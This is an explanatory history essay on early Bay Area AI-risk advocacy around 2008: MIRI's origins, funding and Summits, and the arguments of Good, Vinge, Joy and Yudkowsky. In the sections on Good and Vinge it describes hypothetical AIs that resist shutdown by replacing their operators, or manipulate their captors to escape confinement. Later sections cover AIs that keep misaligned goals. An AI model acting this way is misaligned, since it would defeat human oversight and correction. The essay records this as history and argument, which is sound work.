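# Early AI risk arguments in the Bay Area around 2008 and how outsiders received them

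## What was AI like in 2008, and who had already warned about it?

In the late 2000s a small group of writers and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area argued that machines smarter than people could end human history, and that preventing this deserved money and talent ahead of almost anything else. Most of them worked for or supported the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit co-founded in 2000 by the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Most of the journalists, scientists, AI researchers and donors who heard the argument did not accept it. The state of AI at the time and earlier discussion of superhuman machines help explain their reaction.

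### Useful programs that each did one thing

AI in 2008 was a collection of narrow systems. Software filtered spam, flagged suspicious card payments, recommended films and roughly translated web pages. The most impressive machines were also narrow. In November 2007 a driverless car called Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University, won a race that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held on a closed air base in California. Boss drove about sixty miles among other cars and obeyed the traffic rules, but it had a map of the road network in advance, and the course had no pedestrians.

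A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but the same methods didn't work for the Asian board game Go, which has far too many possible moves. In August 2008 a program called MoGo, running on 800 processors, beat a professional Go player. It needed a nine-stone handicap, which amounts to nine free moves at the start, but Go players still counted the result as a breakthrough. MoGo chose its moves by playing out huge numbers of partly random games from the current position and favouring the moves that won most often.

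Programs were even worse at perception. Digital cameras could find faces, but in yearly contests to find ordinary things such as chairs, dogs and bicycles in photographs, the best programs failed on a great many images. Neural networks, the technique that later changed this, were already old. They are webs of simple computing units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. In 2008 most machine-learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, which had tidier mathematics and did well on the small datasets of the day. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, dates the takeoff of neural networks to 2012, when better hardware let researchers build large ones.

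The Go program MoGo and the self-driving car Boss could each do only one narrow task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle the whole range of problems people can. The few researchers who openly pursued it held the first conference under that name in Memphis in March 2008.

### Fifty years of broken promises

AI researchers date their field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

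Popular accounts exaggerate how optimistic these early researchers were. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts in a study of past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected adult-level machine intelligence within twenty years, while 42 per cent expected it to take more than fifty.

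Still, the founders' promises had raised expectations, and the field lost funding when it failed to meet them. In the early 1970s the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill, and DARPA cut its funding too. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then it shrank as well. The phrase "AI winter", for a collapse of confidence and funding, came from inside the field. Drew McDermott used it in 1984, near the peak of the boom, when he opened a panel of senior researchers who were worried about such a collapse.

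These failures changed what respectable researchers would talk about. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, and he knew of no expert survey on the subject between 1972 and 2005. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser had once run, assembled the collection and may have missed forecasts made in circles they did not know, but the broad pattern fits the histories he read. Someone who raised the subject in 2008 was reopening a question the profession had long avoided, although its main professional society convened a panel on such worries that same year.

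Doubters from outside the field also had a good track record. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers hardly answered him. Muehlhauser, who had expected a poor critique, judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

### Good: an explosion worth having

Fear of thinking machines is much older than the field. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, starts with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over people and urged his readers to destroy every machine. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

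The Singularity Institute later relied on a mechanism described by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

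I. J. Good was in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, and mentioned the danger only in the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He expressed more worry in his less famous papers. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was proposing an association to consider the matter, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained that switching off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, later replace them with robots,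 and turn the public against anyone who objected.

Good also predicted when the machine would arrive. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive before 2000, and in 1970 he said about 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates had passed by 2008. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on them, but they put him among the forecasters the field wanted to forget.

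### Vinge: a threat nobody can stop

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed use of "the Singularity" to a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He popularised the term ten years later with an essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The essay predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge said he would be surprised if this intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

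Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point where our existing models of the future stop working because something smarter than us is driving events. Later authors used the word in other ways, and it commonly refers, loosely, to the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. Vinge saw four ways to get there: a superhuman computer, a network that "wakes up", a very close link between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain.

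Vinge spent much of the essay explaining why nobody could prevent it. Each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that bans the work only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Locking the machine up would not help either. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For each second the masters experience, the prisoner has more than eleven days to think of helpful-sounding advice that would also lead to release. Building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines without them. Vinge saw human extinction as one possible result and was not sure it was the worst.

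His practical advice was more modest. He suggested more work on intelligence amplification, meaning better interfaces, networks and teams of humans and computers, and said he did not want AI research funding cut. He had hoped this route would prove clearly safer but admitted he could not show that it was. He said he would be proved wrong if single neurons computed much more than most people assumed. Hardware might then fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude, progress in chips would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up.

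### The Extropians: enthusiasts on a mailing list

Vinge's readers met online through the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. The Extropians followed a philosophy that Max More, a British-born philosopher, had developed in California. They took their name from "extropy", which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines as a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. More called Extropianism one version of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In 1997 his Extropy Institute gave its address as Marina del Rey, near Los Angeles, so the scene had a base in Southern California before it became a Bay Area scene.

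The list discussed nanotechnology, freezing the dead in the hope of later revival, and "uploading", which researchers now usually call whole brain emulation. This means scanning a particular human brain in fine detail, building a computer model of its cells and connections, and running the model. If it worked, the model would think as the original person did, and its owners could speed it up or copy it. People could then build human-level machine intelligence without understanding how intelligence works.

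*The Tommorow People* (1995), a visiting journalist's article in The Observer, portrayed the Extropians as a subculture with its own T-shirts, a special handshake, invented names and influences ranging from Friedrich Hayek to comic books. It named Robin Hanson, later an economist and one of Yudkowsky's main opponents in debate, as the group's chief thinker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was also on the Extropian mailing list. He apologised there for having written that Extropians were transhumanists who also believed in something like anarcho-capitalism, after More objected that the Extropian principles contained no such doctrine (Bostrom 1997).

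The Extropians made no single claim about AI risk and had no common demand, and most were eager for the technology to arrive. They mattered because of the people they brought together. Muehlhauser credits their mailing list with hundreds of discussions in which new ideas first appeared, many of them before Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others worked them out in public. These connections are also a reason to be careful with counts of early believers, since 18 of the 65 forecasts of human-level AI in Muehlhauser's later study came from one fairly tight-knit group of 1990s futurists who met on this list and a few like it.

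### Joy: stop the research

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large Silicon Valley computer company. His article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reached the wide readership of *Wired* magazine. He said his unease began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them.

Joy grouped three technologies together: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In his account, the products of all three can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered microbe or a tiny machine can multiply, and a small group could make one with knowledge alone, without rare materials or big factories. He thought computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot might exist by 2030. The danger he saw in robots was mostly that people would hand over more and more decisions until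 they depended on the machines too much to switch them off, or that superior robots would outbid people for the necessities of life.

Joy also cited estimates of humanity's chances. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Two years later Bostrom introduced the usual term for such dangers, "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A plague that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation could recover.

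Joy asked for more than any of the other writers. He wanted "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check compliance, as they do under biological weapons treaties but on a much larger scale, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. Kurzweil (2000) answered that autumn that the technologies were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The Singularity Institute agreed with Joy about the stakes and with Kurzweil that the technology was coming, but concluded, as neither of them had, that people should work out in advance how to build the machine safely.

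### Three ideas under one word

By 2008 most people who had heard of the singularity had heard of it from Kurzweil. His 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power to predict a singularity in 2045. He expected the 21st century to bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress, and people to merge with their machines and live more or less as long as they liked. He acknowledged dangers, as his odds show, but his books were hopeful.

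The Singularity Institute also used the word "singularity" in its name but meant something different by it. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post on the institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate three schools of thought about the singularity. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
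| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and our intuitions lag behind | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date new inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being equally smart | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

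Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim.

Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to nuclear fission. Suppose each improvement in a machine's intelligence makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. The total, counting the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.5 the total comes to 2, and if *k* is 0.9 it comes to 10, so the process dies out. Once *k* reaches 1 the sum has no limit, and only physical limits would stop the growth. Bloggers came to call this runaway growth "foom". The argument includes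 no date and does not depend on smooth progress.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to give money. If progress follows a fixed curve, a donor can do little except prepare for it. If the future after superintelligence is wholly unpredictable, nobody can know whether a precaution would help. The intelligence explosion is the version in which early work could change the result, because everything afterwards depends on the first self-improving machine's goals. Yudkowsky belonged to one of the camps he was describing, but his distinction holds on this point regardless.

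Few outsiders drew this distinction. A person who had read about Kurzweil before coming across the Singularity Institute would reasonably expect a date, a curve and a promise of immortality, and would bring any objections they had to those ideas. Even Martin Rees, the British astronomer who had warned about human extinction in *Our Final Century* (2003), placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden recounts, and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. *Superlatvity Exposed* (2009), a post on the blog *Amor Mundi*, listed Kurzweil and Yudkowsky together among futurists whom nobody took seriously outside their own small circle. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reaction in his 2007 post, which added a mock fourth school for people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and concluded that the whole thing was "geek religion".

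## Who argued that AI risk should be a priority, and with what resources?

The Singularity Institute was tiny, taking in about $630,000 in 2009, much of it from a few rich donors. Its founders had originally wanted superhuman AI to arrive sooner.

### From hurrying AI along to fearing it

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the institute now called MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied the money. MIRI says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would also be morally better, so they saw no reason to wait. In 2001 they started work on Flare, a programming language for writing such an AI, but dropped it two years later.

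Between 2000 and 2003, while working out how to give a self-improving machine good goals, Yudkowsky changed his mind and concluded that intelligence alone does not make a mind care about people. A machine could be brilliant at achieving its goals and still have goals that were terrible for us, so its builders would have to work out how to give it good ones before they switched it on. By about 2003 this problem had become the institute's main concern.

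The change was probably more gradual than this suggests. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the mission on the institute's tax form for 2000 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it improves itself. Charities normally file the form for 2000 in the following year, and Yudkowsky published a long design document called *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, so the wording may be a little later than the founding. Either way, he was thinking about the machine's goals early on, and later came to believe that getting them wrong would be the normal result.

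Yudkowsky still planned to build the machine. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book about rationality to attract them. Tyler Emerson, who had a background in nonprofit management and fundraising, became executive director in March 2004. On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, much closer to technology investors and the programmers it hoped to hire.

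Issa Rice wrote the first version of the Timelines Wiki page. The page's summary table contradicts its detailed entries on who started the blog Overcoming Bias and what year the institute changed its name. The entries on Emerson's appointment and the move are more reliable because they cite the institute's own news pages.

### The staff and their allies

Yudkowsky was the institute's research fellow and main writer throughout. Emerson ran the organisation until early 2009, when Michael Vassar took over as president. Vassar handled strategy and outside contacts, and his interests went well beyond AI. By 2011 he wanted to assemble a panel of experts to interpret the research on practical subjects such as diet, partly to show that some people are better than others at working out what is true.

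Anna Salamon, another research fellow, gave talks on forecasting and recruited and trained newcomers. Carl Shulman wrote papers on strategy, including one from 2009 on arms control and intelligence explosions, and worked with Salamon to get the group's ideas into academic publications. Ben Goertzel, who became director of research in September 2007, also ran Novamente, a company trying to build AGI. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with his own small company in Palo Alto, spoke at the institute's 2007 conference and supplied one of the main arguments for expecting trouble, which he called the basic AI drives.

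Two important allies lived far from California. Robin Hanson, the former Extropian, was now an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He agreed that machine intelligence would transform the world but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how. Nick Bostrom ran Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded in 2005. He also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book from Oxford University Press with two chapters by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had no degree and worked for a charity few people had heard of, so appearing in an Oxford book helped him a good deal.

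### Half a million dollars a year

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was the institute's most important donor. For two months from December 2005 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisors before the drive ended. In May 2007 he backed a larger matching drive, for $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) shared the announcement, which said the money would pay for long-term research on safe AI that could improve itself.

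The best account of the institute's finances is *SIAI – An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011), written by a reader of its blog who went through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009. It finds that donations rose sharply in 2006 and that most of the money came from a few people. In 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The institute took in more than it spent every year except 2008, when it seems to have used up money left over from 2007. It did not have enough in reserve to run for a year without new gifts. Brandon Reinhart had expected many small donors and admitted he was wrong. He had no connection with the institute when he began but had decided to donate by the time he finished, so his praise for its efficiency deserves less weight than his figures.

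Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded the institute's salaries when he interviewed its staff in February 2011. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, mostly in room, board and small stipends. The salaries and the programme together came to roughly $406,000 a year, about four fifths of the institute's spending of around $500,000. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The staff gave rough figures in conversation, but Willey followed up with the exact gross receipts for 2009, which were $631,794.

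The institute also reported that a contractor had stolen $118,803 that year, nearly a fifth of its 2009 receipts. Willey, then an intern, discovered the theft in November. An early police notice put the loss at only $51,000, so the institute probably found more as it looked further. The notice is quoted in the comments on *SIAI Fundraising*, a first draft of Reinhart's analysis. The institute sued for the money and, according to Timelines Wiki, eventually got some of it back.

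ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the organisation's 2024 spending as $6.51 million, about thirteen times the 2011 figure, without adjusting for inflation.

### The Singularity Summits

Most outsiders who came across the institute did so through its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it started with Thiel and Kurzweil in 2006. The first was a free one-day event at Stanford University in May. The second, in San Francisco in September 2007, lasted two days and cost about $102,000 to put on.

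By 2008 the institute was charging for tickets. That year's Summit took place in a small theatre in San Jose, and Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, told a mailing list that registration would stop at 500. In October 2009 the Summit moved to New York, where Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees and a weekend ticket price of $498. Many attendees probably paid less, since *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), a notice on the institute's blog, listed discounts for students, for early booking and for anyone who mentioned the event on a blog. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) found the audience mostly male and "almost exclusively nerds of various flavors", from untidy programmers to New Age types looking for transcendence.

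The Summits brought in well-known people, some of whom came to argue against the whole idea. Ticket sales and sponsorship roughly covered expenses, and the 2010 event made a profit. Reinhart considered the Summits the institute's clearest success because they attracted press coverage and potential donors while taking almost nothing away from its other work.

But the Summits did not make the institute's beliefs clear. In 2009 Salamon spoke on "Shaping the intelligence explosion" and Yudkowsky on cognitive biases and giant risks. The rest of the programme, some of which survives in *Singularity Summit 2009*, covered brain emulation, quantum computing and theories of consciousness, and the speakers included the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey. Kurzweil spoke regularly, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reported that he had joined the institute's board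 of directors that year. The institute thought the singularity might kill everyone, but it sold tickets to hear the singularity's most famous optimist, so it is understandable that journalists confused the two positions.

### Finding recruits through blogs

Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about why people reason badly and how they might do better. Yudkowsky became its most prolific contributor, writing an essay almost every day for about two years. These essays, which readers call the Sequences, covered probability, evidence, evolution, the psychology of self-deception and, eventually, AI. In February 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could write posts and vote on them.

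This was a version of the plan Yudkowsky had announced in 2003, to attract talent by writing about rationality. The AI argument is easy to dismiss if you hear it without any background. Someone who had spent a year reading Yudkowsky on why people ignore unfamiliar dangers was more likely to hear it out, and had also had time to come to trust him.

LessWrong quickly brought the institute recruits. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, wrote that fifteen LessWrong readers had spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, working on projects to reduce existential risk. She invited others to come at any time of year. One reply came from an 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school. He had read many of the essays and watched many of the videos, but was only now taking in that people at the institute treated existential risk as "a Real Problem". The staff told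 Karnofsky that the fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations. LessWrong could also produce donors. Reinhart read the institute's tax filings because of a post there and ended up wanting to give.

The institute mostly recruited people who already liked the way Yudkowsky reasoned, so their agreement with him about AI was weaker evidence than agreement from people who had reached the same view independently.

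### Paying for an AGI project

In July 2008 the institute helped to launch OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel directed it, Novamente was the other backer, and Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns. The institute and Novamente overlapped in other ways too. For example, Klein sent the announcement of the 2008 Summit from a Novamente email address.

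The group thought AGI could kill everyone, but this work still fit the institute's stated purpose. Since May 2007, that purpose had been to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI, which involved research on AGI. Goertzel thought that working on real systems was the way to learn how to make them beneficial. His talk at the 2009 Summit proposed reaching beneficial AGI through virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists.

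OpenCog did not follow the order Yudkowsky's argument required. He held that builders must know how to give a self-improving machine stable, good goals before building one, and in 2008 nobody knew how to do that. OpenCog's code was also free for anyone to use, including people with no interest in safety. By 2011 the institute's staff were telling Karnofsky that publishing generally useful knowledge about building AGI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission. They gave this as a reason for having no patents or commercial products, but the same reasoning implies that they should not have supported OpenCog.

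OpenCog probably did little harm, since it never came close to AGI. But it shows that people at the institute in 2008 held quite different views of the danger. Goertzel's work there ended in 2010, and that October he published a critique of what he called its "Scary Idea".

### Did the institute mean to build the first superintelligence itself?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004. His *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), from late 2025, argues that the institute's plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was a bad one, even given what people knew at the time and even if the technical problem had turned out to be fairly easy.

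Dai gave several reasons. The builders would have had to rely on their own untested theory of ethics. A small team could easily miss a flaw, so it could never be confident enough to switch the machine on. If the plan succeeded, a few people would at some point hold enormous power without the consent of most of the world. Dai also thought the plan had encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and had drawn attention away from anyone who wanted to slow down.

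The first version of the post described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected strongly. He had spent about ten years around the institute's researchers and remembered their strategy as making progress on the technical problem, creating a research field around it, and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He saw a huge difference between planning to take over the world and saying that someone legitimate might one day need to use a powerful AI to prevent a disaster. Dai changed the wording to "world-altering".

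The evidence from the time favours Dai on the narrower question of whether the institute intended to build a Friendly AI itself. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, another participant quoted a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky says his job is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He sums up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, hoped to recruit a team later, and expected the project to cost several million dollars a year once it began. Habryka, whose memories are mostly of a later period, accepted after rereading old discussions that there had been a real debate about whether to build it. When the institute rewrote its mission in 2013, it kept a clause about building a smarter-than-human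 intelligence itself "as necessary".

"Take over the world" is harder to judge. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Under that design the staff would not have directed the AI, but they would still have decided for everyone else to switch on something nobody could then overrule. Dai's objection about consent applies to that decision whether or not it counts as taking over the world.

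Yudkowsky was also less certain of the plan than the video suggests. In one of his chapters for Bostrom's book, he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and that he might switch jobs if a better route turned up. Shulman had argued years earlier that a small team could at least stop if it could not show its design was safe. Dai did not find this reassuring. He pointed out that cryptographers have published security proofs that their whole field could check, and have still discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. A small team working quickly and in secret would be far less likely to catch its mistakes.

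Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took the institute's side, partly as devil's advocate. He said that pointing out how bad the plan was settled nothing, because its supporters had always thought it was bad but that the alternatives were worse. He argued that if somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, a large international project would also have to rely on disputed ethics and put a few people in a position to seize power. Dai proposed delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who could then work on the problem. Byrnes replied that most existing geniuses do not work on AI safety, so having more of them would speed up dangerous research as well. Much of their disagreement depends on whether anyone could have delayed AI for the decades Dai's proposal needed.

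Byrnes also doubted that the institute's plan to build its own AI had started a race. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. But that influence came from talks and personal connections, which didn't depend on the plan. Byrnes guessed that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, had never seen the institute as a competitor and had expected it to fail to build anything powerful.

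## Why did they expect an advanced AI to be dangerous unless carefully designed?

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and their allies expected a capable machine to do harm in pursuit of almost any goal, even if it didn't hate people, unless its builders chose the goal with great care and managed to install it. Most of the argument is in two texts. In a chapter for Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that good goals would not appear on their own. In his paper on the basic AI drives, presented in March 2008, Omohundro argued that even a goal that sounds harmless could cause trouble.

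### A clever machine need not be a kind one

In June 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), in a message titled *Two draft papers*. He called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. The chapter tries to correct what readers mean by intelligence. People hear the word and think of Einstein, or of a starving professor with an IQ of 160. Yudkowsky meant whatever separates people from mice and chimpanzees, which includes persuading others and making long-term plans as well as doing mathematics. On that scale, the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. He answered the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that intelligence produced the gun.

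He then described intelligence by its results, as an "optimization process" that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. If a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport. In the same way, people might have no idea what a superhuman machine would do next and still be confident that the world would end up matching its goals.

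People are bad at guessing those goals because humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in their place, and they do this even when they know better. Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The subjects still tended to treat it as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. The artists who drew covers for old science fiction magazines made a similar mistake when they showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if aliens would share human sexual attraction.

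Human minds are a tiny fraction of the minds that could exist. Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, so nobody could assume that a machine would share any particular human feeling. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it would also have to want to. He thought pessimists and optimists both overlooked this when they concluded that an AI would wipe us out or cure diseases just because it could.

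This part of the chapter shows that the range of possible goals is huge, but not how likely each goal is. Engineers aim for particular results, test what they build and throw away what fails, rather than picking designs at random. The size of the range shows only that a machine won't have good goals unless somebody gives it those goals. The case for danger therefore depends on how easily builders could fail when they try to do that.

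### Choosing the wrong goal, or failing to install the right one

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean both a machine with good goals and the technique of building one. People often told him this was impossible, because a clever enough machine could rewrite its own code and remove any restriction. He answered that being able to change your goals doesn't give you a reason to. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. A machine with good goals would have the same reason to keep them. It might still change them by accident, but engineers already used computer-checked proofs to verify chips with 155 million transistors, and he hoped an AI could check changes to itself in a similar way. By the same argument, a machine with bad goals would have just as much reason to keep them.

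He divided the possible failures into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal, so they help nobody even if the machine works perfectly. His example was a programmer who designs an AI to bring about communism, sincerely believing, as many early communists did, that it will make people happy. The AI would keep pursuing communism even if it made people miserable, whereas an AI that aimed at their happiness could notice the problem and try something else.

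In a technical failure, the builders choose a reasonable goal but misunderstand what their code does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a well-known story in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

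The tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collects decades of retellings, found no original source and many contradictions. The tanks are American in some versions and Soviet in others, and the network's mistake involves clouds, shadows, the time of day or film development. In the early 1960s, L. N. Kanal and N. C. Randall did build a system at Philco-Ford to find tanks in aerial photographs. Their method removed overall differences in brightness, and Kanal recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

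The tank story probably began with a question from the audience. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that about fifty years earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles on recognising tanks, he had suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. His email appears in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post. Fredkin never claimed that anyone had confirmed his suspicion, but later storytellers presented it as fact. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had criticised AI in the 1960s, gave the story its standard form in 1992.

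Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, but the problem it illustrates is real. The same LessWrong post describes a dog whose owner thought he was teaching it to roll over, when it had learned to point its head at his crotch and shuffle to the right until it flipped over. Researchers have also deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. These cases show that a learner can perform well in training for the wrong reason. They don't show how often that happens, or whether a much more capable learner would do it too.

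### The argument with Bill Hibbard

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky quoted this in his chapter as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a machine that had learned to value smiling faces might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

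Hibbard was annoyed. He first responded that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's, and that he had replaced the 2001 idea with a better one in 2004. He also argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than we do, so a tiny smiley face would not fool it. Yudkowsky explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had put the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. Yudkowsky admitted that his own *Creating Friendly AI* was a fair example of what not to do, and offered to link to Hibbard's reply.

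In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard thought this showed a "preference for drama over reason".

In the most important message of the exchange, sent on 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human smile. But he argued that it might still put both in the category it valued. The labels marking photographs as good or bad examples come from the trainers, and the machine has to guess what rule they were following. Early in its development, the machine is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, so the trainers never get the chance to label them as bad examples.

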